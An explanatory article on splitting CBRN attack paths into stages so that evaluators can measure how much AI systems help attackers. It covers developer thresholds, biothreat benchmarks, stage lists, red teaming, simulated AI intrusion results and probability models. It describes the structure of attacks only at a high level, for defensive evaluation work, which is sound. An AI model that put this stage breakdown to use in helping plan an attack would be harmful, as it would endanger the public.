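# Splitting threat models for AI-enabled physical harm into stages for capability evaluation

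## What a staged threat model is and why evaluators use one

A staged threat model breaks down how someone could cause a particular harm into steps that an analyst can judge separately. AI developers and outside testers use these threat models to study whether an AI system could help a person or group carry out a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Because evaluators cannot run the attack, they write down the steps an attacker would have to follow, test the system on partial or harmless versions of them, and use the results to assess the path as a whole.

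The idea of splitting a threat into stages is decades older than modern AI, and most of its vocabulary comes from reliability engineering and computer security. The terms are easier to learn from a harmless example.

### The basic terms

An amateur cook who has promised a friend a three-tier wedding cake must plan it, buy the ingredients, bake the tiers, stack and ice them, and deliver the cake across town intact. Each of these is a *stage*, a part of the path that the cook must complete and that an onlooker can judge separately. A *threat model* describes an attacker, the path to the harm, and the obstacles along it. The equivalent for the cake would describe the cook, the path to the finished and delivered cake, and obstacles such as a small oven, a hot day, and a lack of practice at stacking.

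Suppose the cook also has an AI system. The *baseline* is what the cook could have managed without it, using cookbooks, videos and help from a relative. The *uplift* is the improvement over that baseline. Uplift depends on the person as much as on the system, since a pastry chef gains little from advice that would greatly help an amateur. It can also be large at one stage and zero at the next. The AI may write an excellent baking schedule but be no help when the top tier starts to slide during the drive.

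A *capability evaluation* tests what an AI system can do. Evaluators usually try to get the best performance they can from the system, because an attacker might do the same. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, testers seek to give a model suitable extra software and computing power before they judge it. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, explains this "if-then" logic in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). If a model gains an ability that could enable extreme harm, the developer must act. A further threshold determines whether the model is safe enough to release once the safeguards are in place.

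### Where the method comes from

Engineers drew the first diagrams of this kind to study accidents. In the early 1960s H. A. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the *fault tree* for the US Air Force to analyze how the launch control system of its Minuteman missile might fail dangerously. To build a fault tree, an engineer starts with the unwanted event and works backwards to the failures that could produce it, then to the failures that could produce those. Faults are joined with AND if they must all occur together, or with OR if any one is enough. An engineer who knows how often the parts fail can then calculate the probability of the unwanted event.

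An *event tree* runs forwards from a single mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which Norman Rasmussen's team completed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, estimated how often a nuclear power station might suffer a serious accident. It used event trees to set out the possible sequences and fault trees to estimate the chance that each safety system would fail. The chance at every branch in an event tree depends on what has already happened. Staged threat models keep this feature by giving each stage a conditional success probability, which is the chance that someone who has completed all the earlier stages will complete that one.

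In his 1999 article *Attack Trees*, the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier applied the tree to deliberate harm, where attackers, unlike valves, look for ways around obstacles. The attacker's goal, such as opening a safe, is at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. Schneier labelled the branches with details such as the cost of an attack or whether it needs special equipment, so that a defender could identify the attacks a thief with a given budget could afford. Because the feasible attacks depend on the attacker, an *attack tree* is of little use until someone has specified who the attacker is.

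The *kill chain* has a simpler structure. Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin of the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin published theirs in 2011, borrowing a military term for the sequence from finding a target to striking it. They divided an intrusion into a computer network into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the intruder's final actions inside the network. They wanted to show defenders where to detect and stop well-funded intruders who kept coming back. An intruder must complete all seven phases, so a defender can stop an attempt by blocking any one of them.

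Nobody designed these tools to measure how much a new technology helps an attacker, so evaluators have to go through the same path twice, once with the AI system and once without it, and compare the results. They also lack anything like the records of component failures that nuclear engineers often use for their estimates. Estimates for the most advanced AI systems are mostly qualitative, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that when there are numbers, they often come from consulting experts. The method has also always limited analysts to the stages somebody thought to list, so they may miss a route that a new technology opens.

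### Why a benchmark score is not a risk estimate

AI developers have many test scores because benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking them, are cheap enough to run on every new model. But even a very high score on biology questions supports few conclusions by itself about the risk of an attack.

Suppose the cook's AI system scores 95% on a written baking exam. Suppose also that, with a cookbook, the cook plans well nine times in ten but gets a stacked cake across town intact only one time in ten. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the other stages. The chance of managing both is 9 in 100. An AI system that made the planning perfect would raise that to 10 in 100, while one that helped the cook deliver the cake intact five times in ten would raise it to 45 in 100. Yet the exam might not include any questions about the journey.

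Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put the general point as a formula. For one path to harm, they write the expected harm in a year as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in the year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm that a success does. They work out the product with AI and without it, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. A benchmark score is none of these three quantities. It can serve as a *key risk indicator*, a measurable result from which an analyst estimates one of them, and the one it bears on most directly is P. How many people would try, and how much damage a success would do, are matters that a test of the model's knowledge leaves open.

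A score is imperfect evidence even about P. Anterola and colleagues collect results from a simulated corporate network where an AI agent must complete 32 steps to carry out an intrusion. The example comes from computer security, where such tests are much easier to run than in biology. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average but never finished the intrusion in ten attempts. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released two months later, averaged 22 steps and finished twice in ten attempts. A model that completes half the steps on average can therefore have much less than a 50% chance of completing the intrusion. Ten attempts are also very few, and the exact statistical interval for two successes in ten is about 3% to 56%. The success rate kept rising as testers let the models process more text, so a score means little unless the text budget is stated. Every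 run also began from the same fixed point of entry, so the test left out a stage that a real intruder has to get through.

Stages are supposed to close the gap between the score and the risk by dividing P into parts small enough to test. The evaluator matches each test to a stage, estimates how much the result should change the chance that a particular kind of attacker completes that stage, and then combines the stages into a figure for the path. All three tasks require judgement. For instance, an answer that an expert marks as correct may not help a beginner if the stage depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing.

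How far the method can go at present depends on the field. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues produce numerical estimates, though they describe their inputs as illustrative. For biological attacks, they set up the same structure but conclude that the public evidence is too thin to support a number, so they use the model to identify which evidence is missing. This is less informative than a risk estimate, but a benchmark score alone would not identify those gaps.

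### What the companies' thresholds presuppose

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first policies with capability thresholds in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies have followed. Staged threat models have practical consequences at the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, because developers have committed to protecting a model more heavily if they judge that it has crossed one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets two thresholds. The first covers weapons of existing kinds. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The second covers novel weapons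 with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if it can replace scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could go from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines novices as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it completes the full engineering cycle of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention. The April 2025 text is still in force, and OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach in a separate document on its legal obligations,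 published in May.

Google's wording, which covers Google DeepMind's Gemini models, is the shortest. A model at the "critical" level gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", with severe additional expected harm. In April 2026 Google added a lower, "tracked" level for attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, has a section on threat modelling followed by assessments against both levels.

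| Threshold | Who the attacker is | What the AI system makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, existing kinds of weapon | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | The whole path, from design to deployment | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
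| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Developing a novel threat, or completing the engineering cycle | Not stated |
| Google, tracked | Actors with low to medium resources | Reference scenarios that end in significant harm | A world without generative AI |
| Google, critical | Actors with low to medium resources | Reference scenarios that end in severe harm | A world without generative AI |

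Each of these presupposes a path to harm and an actor, even if in one case the actor is the AI system itself. The companies are fairly open about this. OpenAI will track a category of risk only if it can "identify a causal pathway for a severe harm". Google starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets its critical levels at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. In May, Anthropic (2026) rewrote its threshold for novel weapons, saying it did so "to better track the threat model of concern".

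The paths end at different points, though. OpenAI's High level stops at creating the threat, Anthropic's thresholds extend to deployment, and Google's extend to the harm itself. A model that helped a novice with every stage through creation but none after it could meet OpenAI's wording but not Anthropic's or Google's. Anterola and colleagues find a similar split in the companies' cyber thresholds, where OpenAI's depend on what the model can do and Google's depend on what would happen as a result. They attribute the split to the companies setting their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification.

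The baselines differ too. A comparison with the tools of 2021 counts everything AI has added since then, including early gains that a comparison with the best models of 2023 leaves out. Fixed dates prevent what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds only a little to the one before and nobody adds up the total. But they are awkward to test against, because ordinary search engines now return answers written by AI, and an evaluator who wants a comparison group to use the internet of 2021 has to reconstruct it.

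Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons not only presupposes a path to harm but also makes a claim about which part of the path is hardest. The policy describes scarce expertise as "currently the primary barrier". If that is right, a model that can replace the experts increases the risk a great deal, but if the main obstacle lies at another stage, the model increases it much less and a test of its expertise would overstate the danger.

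The thresholds do not specify which tests to run, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will show whether a model has crossed one. To choose tests well, evaluators need to know which stage is the bottleneck, meaning the one whose improvement would most raise the chance of completing the whole path. They also need to know when a test of a single stage gives the right signal about that path. Such a test can cause false alarm if the model excels at a stage that was never much of an obstacle, or false reassurance if the model fails at a stage that an attacker could complete by other means.

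## Choosing the scenario and listing its stages

Before evaluators can look for a bottleneck, they have to decide whose attack they are modelling and what stages that attacker would have to complete. Mistakes here are hard to spot later, because a test result looks just as precise when the scenario behind it doesn't make sense.

### Choosing the scenario

A *scenario* is one combination of actor, target and type of weapon. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) begin the six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* with these three headings, but call the type of weapon the "vector". They tested the method on cyberattacks, for which other organizations had already published suitable lists, including a five-level scale of attackers from hobbyists to the most capable states.

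Combining the lists gave 560 possible scenarios, too many to model. Murray and colleagues cut the number by dropping unrealistic combinations, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence target, and by favouring scenarios that resemble past attacks. They also looked for scenarios that capture the ways AI might help attackers, by making them more skilled, letting them attack more often, or enabling attacks that used to be impossible. They added a few novel elements because a set chosen purely from history would contain only old kinds of attack.

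History is a weaker guide to mass physical harm. Very few deliberate biological attacks are on record, as Anterola and colleagues point out, and the cases differ widely in who the attackers were and what they did. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tests for AI agents, recommends basing threat models both on past attempts and on what new technology may make possible. Evaluators who do this still rely heavily on their own judgement of what is plausible. Outsiders can check that judgement only if the evaluators publish the scenarios they dropped and their reasons.

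For biology, Anterola and colleagues use five scenarios. They distinguish four levels of attacker: a novice with basic scientific training, a semi-skilled person with roughly a master's degree, an expert team with doctorates and access to a laboratory, and a state programme. The target is always the civilian population. Fixing the target keeps the table short, but the scenarios then cannot show an AI system helping an attacker choose one. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, note that the choice of target may influence the choice of weapon, or the other way round.

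Other analysts have set the scope of their scenarios differently. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers a single scenario, an epidemic started by a lone attacker. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents separately, with planning and physical stages for each. Both may involve some of the same physical work, but an evaluator can specify an attacker's skills and resources only for deliberate attacks.

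It helps to write down the chosen scenario in enough detail that a reader can dispute it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, gives sample wording for a novice scenario that specifies a small group, a maximum level of education, a modest budget and a goal. It also states the assumption that specialized laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such people. The summary of each test then names the threat model that the test serves, so a reader who doubts the assumption will know which results to discount.

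### Why novices, experts and states need separate models

Uplift depends on the attacker, as the invented example below shows. The path has three stages, A, B and C. Each percentage is the chance of succeeding at a stage given success at the earlier stages, so multiplying across a row gives the chance of completing the path. The AI system raises every attacker's chance at stage A to 95% and doesn't change their chances at B or C.

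| Attacker | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, without AI | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.45% |
| Novice, with AI | 95% | 5% | 30% | 1.4% |
| Expert team, without AI | 90% | 60% | 30% | 16.2% |
| Expert team, with AI | 95% | 60% | 30% | 17.1% |

The novice's chance of success more than triples, while the expert team's rises by about a twentieth of its starting value, but both gain roughly one percentage point. Which gain matters more depends on how many novices and expert teams would try, and on how much harm each would do if they succeeded. An evaluator who averaged the two into one "attacker" could not compare these gains. Choosing test participants would also be difficult, because a result from doctoral students is weak evidence about people who have never worked in a laboratory.

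Ackerman and colleagues argue that evaluators have paid too little attention to low-skilled actors. They think these actors are more likely than capable ones to attempt a biological attack, have more to gain from an AI system, and can still do substantial harm. Low-skilled actors are also hard to test for, because a novice with bad intentions may ask an AI system almost exactly what a harmless beginner would ask.

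A state starts from a far higher baseline, since it can pay specialists and build laboratories. Ackerman and colleagues associate states with the risk of industrial-scale production or new agents. A small group has difficulty finding staff and premises, whereas a government has to worry more about foreign intelligence services noticing a large programme. Anterola and colleagues match their novice scenario to the three companies' lower thresholds and their expert-team scenarios to the upper ones, and they report that none of the thresholds extends to state programmes.

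### Four published stage lists

Once the scenario is fixed, the evaluator lists its stages. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) used five stages and tested whether GPT-4 helped people answer questions about each. Anterola and colleagues started from those five, compared them with two other biosecurity models and ended up with six. Ackerman and colleagues use nine top-level categories. The table matches the headings by kind of work. The match is approximate because similar headings do not always cover the same work.

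| Kind of work | OpenAI (2024) | Anterola and colleagues | Ackerman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding and planning | Ideation | Ideation | Bioweapon determination, target selection, agent determination |
| Obtaining what is needed | Acquisition | Acquisition | Acquisition |
| Producing or altering the agent | Magnification | Enhancement | Production |
| Making it usable as a weapon | Formulation | Formulation | Weaponization |
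| Using it | Release | Delivery | Delivery and execution, attack enhancement |
| Avoiding discovery | No separate stage | Evasion | Operational security |

In the third row, OpenAI's *magnification* means making more of something, while *enhancement* in the list by Anterola and colleagues means changing its properties. Their list has no stage named for production, so a test that OpenAI would file under magnification has no obvious place in it. Enhancement is also optional for a novice who wants a weapon of an existing kind. If the evaluator treats it as required and gives it a low chance of success, the novice's whole path will look harder than it is.

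Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, use a "risk chain" that draws on one Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose published in 2023. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies a related chain of seven steps to ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins. It judges, in an openly subjective assessment, that the model could make four of the steps easier (design, build, learn and weaponization). Biological engineers also use "design", "build" and "learn" as names for parts of a cycle that they repeat until a product works, so real projects return to earlier steps. RAND's researchers present their chain as a sequence but accept that real planning often does not follow one.

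Unlike the other lists, Anterola and colleagues' list labels the main type of barrier at each stage. Ideation mostly requires information, while acquisition is limited by physical access and suppliers' screening. Enhancement and formulation require tacit knowledge. Delivery faces physical and operational barriers, and evasion faces institutional ones. The labels help an evaluator see which stages a written exam can test, but they can be disputed. Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier.

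Existing tests cover the stages unevenly, and most measure ideation and parts of enhancement. Anterola and colleagues examined seven candidate indicators for biology and found none specific to delivery, and none of the seven covers evasion.

People who draw up lists for other purposes divide the path differently. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, arrange possible safeguards by the steps in creating a biological threat. A workshop described in RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (2026) also looked for safeguards, but its "risk chain" had components such as AI model capabilities and critical infrastructure. These are places where a government or company could intervene, but an evaluator could not use critical infrastructure as a stage because it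 is not a step an attacker completes. Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, warn that the meaning of an evaluation result depends on design choices that testers often leave implicit, and the choice of stage list is easy to leave out of a report.

### The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework

Ackerman and colleagues have published the most detailed of these schemes, though it covers only bacterial threats so far. They built it in response to three complaints about earlier benchmarks.

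Their main complaint is that benchmark designers tend to gather as many questions on as many topics as they can, so the total score conceals which questions belong together. If a model fails three quarters of the questions on practical know-how, but the quarter it gets right adds up to fairly complete instructions for one important task, a 25% score would understate the danger. The score can also make a model seem to have improved much more than it has if ten or twenty questions all depend on one underlying skill, because a model that acquires the skill gains on all of them at once.

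They illustrate the point with two imaginary models and 100 questions. The first model answers 40 correctly and the second answers 50, so the second looks more dangerous. But if the questions are sorted into ten groups of ten, each measuring a different aspect of risk, the first model might answer four questions in every group, while the second answers all the questions in five groups and none in the rest. It is then no longer obvious which model is more dangerous. If the groups represented ten stages an attacker had to complete, the second model would provide no help with half of them.

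Ackerman and colleagues also criticize earlier benchmarks for concentrating on sophisticated threats and ignoring differences in attackers' ability, and for leaving out work that is not strictly biological, such as choosing a target and avoiding discovery, even though it interacts with the technical work. They want benchmarks to cover the decision to attack as well, because access to an AI system might make someone more confident of success and so more willing to try. In the formula for expected harm, that would raise the number of attempts even if the system did not make each attempt more likely to succeed.

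The framework has five levels. *Categories* are broad areas of activity, and *elements* are their components. *Tasks* are specific activities that contribute to an element. *Queries* are questions someone might need answered to complete a task, and *prompts* are the exact words they type into an AI system to get an answer. For the wedding cake, baking might be a category, baking the bottom tier an element, setting the oven a task, and "How long does a wide tier need to bake?" a query. A single query can lead to several prompts, since people phrase questions differently and try again if the first answer is poor.

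To fill in the levels, the team showed a draft list to ten biosecurity experts, whose current or former employers included US government bodies, universities and think tanks. This produced nine categories and 27 elements. The same experts then identified 117 tasks and marked each as essential or merely helpful. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote 2,991 queries. The team cut these to 1,361 by removing queries that were easy to answer without AI, merging duplicates, and setting aside those that applied to terrorism in general.

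A short list of stages compresses many tasks into a few headings. The first three categories, which cover decisions about the weapon and its target, contain 30 of the 117 tasks and 405 of the 1,361 queries. Most of this material fits only under "ideation" in OpenAI's list of five headings. Another 13 tasks concern operational security, which has no separate heading in that list.

Each prompt belongs to a task, and each task to an element and a category, so an evaluator can add up results at any of these levels. If a new technology changes one part of the path, only the tasks it affects need revision. The experts also persuaded the team to drop the word "chain", because the process had feedback loops and alternative routes, even though some elements usually come in order. The team called its list a "schema" instead.

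The structure convincingly answers the complaint about scattered questions, but it deals less thoroughly with differences between attackers. The experts recorded whether a task depends on the agent, the objective or the pathway, but the published labels do not show which kind of actor would need it. Differences in ability are reflected mainly in the mix of people who wrote the questions, and the non-experts were graduate students or people of similar ability, some of them specialists in terrorism. The schema includes non-technical work, but the team set aside operational questions that were not specific to biological attacks, with good reason, because they would fit better in a general security benchmark. An attacker still has to solve those problems, so anyone estimating the chance of completing the whole path will also need that benchmark.

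### Where to cut

A good stage ends in a result that an outsider could observe. "Bake the tiers" qualifies because it produces tiers that anyone can inspect. "Understand baking" does not, because it has no definite end and a cook may understand baking well enough for one recipe but not for the next. Without an observable result, nobody can tell whether a test participant has completed the stage, and experts estimating the chance of completing it will each be estimating something slightly different.

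Each stage should also have a plausible test, meaning a task whose result would change the evaluator's estimate for that stage. The test may be a harmless surrogate task that needs similar skills. *ABC-Bench* recommends that each task in a benchmark correspond to a step on the path, so that the results together inform an assessment of the whole. If a stage has no test but an attacker must complete it, it should stay on the list, marked "untested". Otherwise the list will gradually shrink to the stages that are convenient to measure.

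Finally, the output of each stage should be the starting point of the next. The evaluator can then supply that output when testing a later stage alone, and can avoid counting the same failure against the attacker twice. Evasion fits this criterion poorly. Anterola and colleagues place it last, but their description of it includes screening that an attacker would meet during acquisition. Ackerman and colleagues state that operational security spans all stages. Anterola and colleagues also describe trials that cover only the other five stages as covering the "full chain". It is probably better to treat the risk of discovery as a condition on every stage than as a final stage.

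Murray and colleagues use similar practical rules. They leave out steps that are useful but unnecessary, and steps that could fail only for a reason an earlier step already covers. They also avoid steps whose outcome would change which steps the attacker takes next. Otherwise, they keep splitting until an expert could estimate each piece and until they have captured each way AI might affect it.

If the stages are too broad, an evaluator has little to test. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) summarizes all CBRN misuse in three steps: a model has CBRN capabilities, someone releases an agent, and many people are injured or die. This summary is accurate, and Chin uses it to compare very different kinds of AI risk. But it is not much use for evaluation, because everything the attacker has to do falls between the first and second steps. Broad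 stages also hide the differences that matter most. If one stage includes both writing a plan and carrying it out by hand, a high score on planning questions can be mistaken for evidence about the manual work.

Splitting a scenario too finely causes problems that are harder to notice. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who estimates a large step draws on a general sense of how often people manage it. If the analyst splits that step into specific actions, the estimate leaves out any other way of getting the same result. Experts may also picture different methods for different actions, in which case the combined figure doesn't describe an attack that anyone could carry out. Each extra step also adds work to the exercise.

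Small errors at each step also compound. Suppose the true chance of completing each step is 90%, but cautious experts put it at 80%. Over three steps, the estimate for the path is 51% when it should be 73%. Over ten steps, it is 11% when it should be 35%, which is less than a third of the true value and falsely reassuring.

Sometimes it is better not to split a step. Murray and colleagues leave a step whole if there are data on its outcome but not on the mechanisms behind it. For example, a bakery may know how many of its cakes arrive intact but not how many were damaged by heat, potholes or hard braking. Replacing the known figure with three guesses would make the model more detailed but less accurate. With a hierarchy like that of Ackerman and colleagues, evaluators can write tests for individual tasks but estimate probabilities for larger blocks.

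### Chemical, radiological and nuclear threat models

Almost everything above comes from biology, and the stages do not all apply in the same way to chemical threats. A small starting amount of a biological agent may be enough to produce more, but chemical agents do not multiply, so quantity is a larger part of the problem. Chemical models therefore need to give more weight to controlled materials and to practical chemistry at scale. An international treaty restricts the most relevant substances.

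For radiological weapons, the main barrier is access to radioactive material, which governments license and guard. For nuclear weapons, it is access to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. Producing this material requires industrial plants of the kind that states run and international inspectors monitor. An AI system that explained the physics perfectly would not remove that barrier. The plausibility rule of Murray and colleagues would exclude a novice with a nuclear weapon but not a state programme. A single "CBRN" scenario with a single "attacker" therefore combines paths whose hardest parts have little in common.

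Much less evaluation work on radiological and nuclear weapons is public. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and 408 on chemistry, but none on either of these weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological risk only as a subject for research. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it did not run nuclear and radiological evaluations internally. It relied on a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and did not publish the results.

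Policy research also concentrates on biology. Chin discusses CBRN as one category but maps a detailed pathway only for a biological case. RAND's *Mitigating Risks at the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons* adds chemical threats. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) covers all four types, but it is an agenda for research that has yet to be done. Secrecy explains some of the gap, and governments may well know more than they publish. Still, the public evidence behind a reassuring statement about "CBRN risk" is likely to be about biology.

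### Paths that nobody listed

If the list omits a path to harm, no test will measure how much an AI system helps with it, and good results on the listed paths may be mistaken for evidence that the whole threat is under control.

Omitting a required stage and omitting an alternative route bias the estimate in opposite directions. An evaluator who forgets a required stage in effect assumes that every attacker completes it, so the attack looks easier than it is. Forgetting an alternative route makes the attack look harder than it is, because an attacker who fails on the listed route might succeed on the other. The second mistake is more dangerous, and new technology is more likely to cause it, since an AI tool may let an attacker skip a step altogether. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* mentions this possibility as well as that of AI making steps easier.

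Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. As far as they know, nobody on their team and none of their experts has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so the list depends on past cases and deduction. Attackers may be more motivated to find an unusual route than the people trying to anticipate them. The team may have added to the difficulty by asking the experts for tasks that would remain core requirements for at least five years and would not change with each new piece of technology. This rule keeps the benchmark stable but steers the experts away from routes that depend on recent advances. The framework does not yet cover automated laboratories or specialized biological AI tools.

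Their main remedy is to combine benchmarks with *red teaming*, in which people play the attacker and look for whatever works. Red teamers can start from the attacker's goal rather than the stage list, and any successful route that does not fit the list shows where it is incomplete. The team also plans exercises in which participants of varying skill play different adversaries, partly to find prompts that its other methods miss.

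Publishing the list for criticism would also help, but a complete list of tasks could guide an attacker. Ackerman and colleagues therefore restrict the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users, and the public version of their schema gives only headings for the last four categories (weaponization, delivery, attack enhancement and operational security). Most outside readers therefore cannot check what is missing from those categories.

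## Connecting the stages with AND, OR and conditional probabilities

After listing the stages, an evaluator has to decide how they connect. An attacker may need to complete every stage, or may have several ways of completing one of them, and each case uses a different formula. Anterola and colleagues include both cases in their model of cyberattacks, and the same formulas apply to any path to harm.

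### The two formulas

Stages that an attacker must all complete meet at an *AND gate*. The chance of completing the whole path is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where n is the number of stages and p₁ to pₙ are their conditional success probabilities, so p₂, for example, assumes success at the first stage. If three stages have conditional success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, then P is 0.06. This is the chain rule of probability. It holds exactly even when the stages influence one another, provided that each p really is conditional on what came before.

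An *OR gate* is a point where any one of several alternatives is enough. The cook with the wedding cake might drive it across town or, if the car won't start, borrow a friend's van. If the alternatives are independent, meaning that failure at one does not change the chance of success at another, the chance that at least one works is

p = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

where m is the number of alternatives and a₁ to aₘ are their chances of success. Each bracket is the chance that one alternative fails, so the product of the brackets is the chance that they all fail. With two alternatives at 0.1 and 0.2, both fail with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the stage succeeds with probability 0.28. That figure then becomes one of the p's in the AND formula.

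The 0.28 figure assumes that the attacker can try both alternatives. An attacker with time or money for only one has a 0.2 chance of success if they pick the better one, or 0.15 on average if they pick at random. Trying both can yield less than 0.28 if the alternatives share a weakness. If everyone who succeeds by the harder method would also have succeeded by the easier one, the chance stays at 0.2.

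### Why scores from separate tests cannot simply be multiplied

The AND formula needs conditional probabilities, but tests of separate stages usually measure something else. Suppose evaluators test the same large group of people on stages A, B and C, and let everyone attempt every stage whether or not they passed the one before. One person in ten is skilled and completes each stage with probability 0.8. The others complete each stage with probability 0.1. The average score at every stage is

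0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

and multiplying the three averages gives 0.17³, or about 0.005. The share of people who would really complete all three stages is

0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.052

which is more than ten times as high.

The multiplication gives the wrong result because the people who reach stage B are, on average, more skilled than those who started. Skilled people are 10% of the starters, 47% of those who complete stage A, and 88% of those who complete both stages. The conditional success rate therefore rises with each stage, as the second row of the table shows. The third row adds an AI system that raises only the unskilled people's chance at stage A, from 0.1 to 0.5.

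| | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score when everyone attempts every stage | 17% | 17% | 17% | 0.5% |
| Success rate among those who reach the stage | 17% | 43% | 71% | 5.2% |
| Success rate among those who reach the stage, with AI help at stage A | 53% | 21% | 51% | 5.6% |

The AI system has changed the success rates at stages B and C without helping anyone at those stages, because more unskilled people now reach them. An evaluator who updated the figure for stage A but kept the old 43% and 71% would forecast that 16% of people complete the path, nearly three times the true rate. Multiplying the wrong figures can therefore overstate the risk as well as understate it.

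Dependence has the opposite effect at an OR gate. If the same group had two ways of completing one stage, each with an average success rate of 17%, the OR formula would give 31%. The true figure is 27%, because people who fail at one way are more likely to be unskilled and so to fail at the other. Stages can also compete with each other, in which case the product of their separate scores is too high. For example, a cook who rushes the baking to leave more time for icing may produce tiers that are hard to stack.

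The simplest remedy is to model each kind of attacker separately. GovAI's model of lone attackers sorts people into three groups by scientific training, gives each group its own success rates, and then adds the groups together. Some error remains because people within a group still differ. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber model leaves out correlation between stages and does not adjust the stage probabilities for the type of attacker. They correctly note that the chain rule does not require independent stages, but it does require the probability of each stage to be conditional on the earlier ones, and estimates that leave out correlation do not meet that requirement.

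A *Bayesian network* handles the problem more fully. It is a diagram of linked quantities in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. In the example above, "skill" would feed into all three stages. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, recommend these networks for capturing dependence that simpler models often miss, and for updating estimates as test results arrive. The drawback is that they need more inputs. Even this small network needs seven (the share of skilled people and two success rates for each stage), while the chain rule needs three. Jackson and colleagues warn that larger networks become hard to compute and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated figures for them.

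### Retries, time limits and outside help

Multiplying single-try probabilities across the stages models an attacker who gets one try at each stage and gives up after the first failure. Most people would try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the OR formula with the same alternative repeated. For example, a stage with a 20% chance of success per try has a 67% chance over five tries.

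Retries help much less when people fail for a lasting reason. If one person in five has the necessary knack and always succeeds, while the rest never do, the success rate is 20% on the first try and still 20% after five. A test that allows only one try cannot distinguish this from a case where everyone has a 20% chance on each try. Evaluators can tell the two apart by letting participants repeat the task and recording every attempt.

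Time limits connect the stages, because a month used on one is no longer available for the next. Suppose a path has three stages, each try takes a month, and each try succeeds 20% of the time. An attacker with three months must succeed on every try, which has a probability of 0.8%, the product of the three success rates. With six months the chance of completing the path is 10%, and with twelve it is 44%. An AI system that halved the length of each try would allow twelve tries in six months and so raise the six-month chance from 10% to 44%, but a test that measured only the success rate per try would not detect this uplift.

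AI agents are similarly limited by their text budget. In the simulated corporate network that Anterola and colleagues discuss, raising that budget tenfold brought gains of up to 59%.

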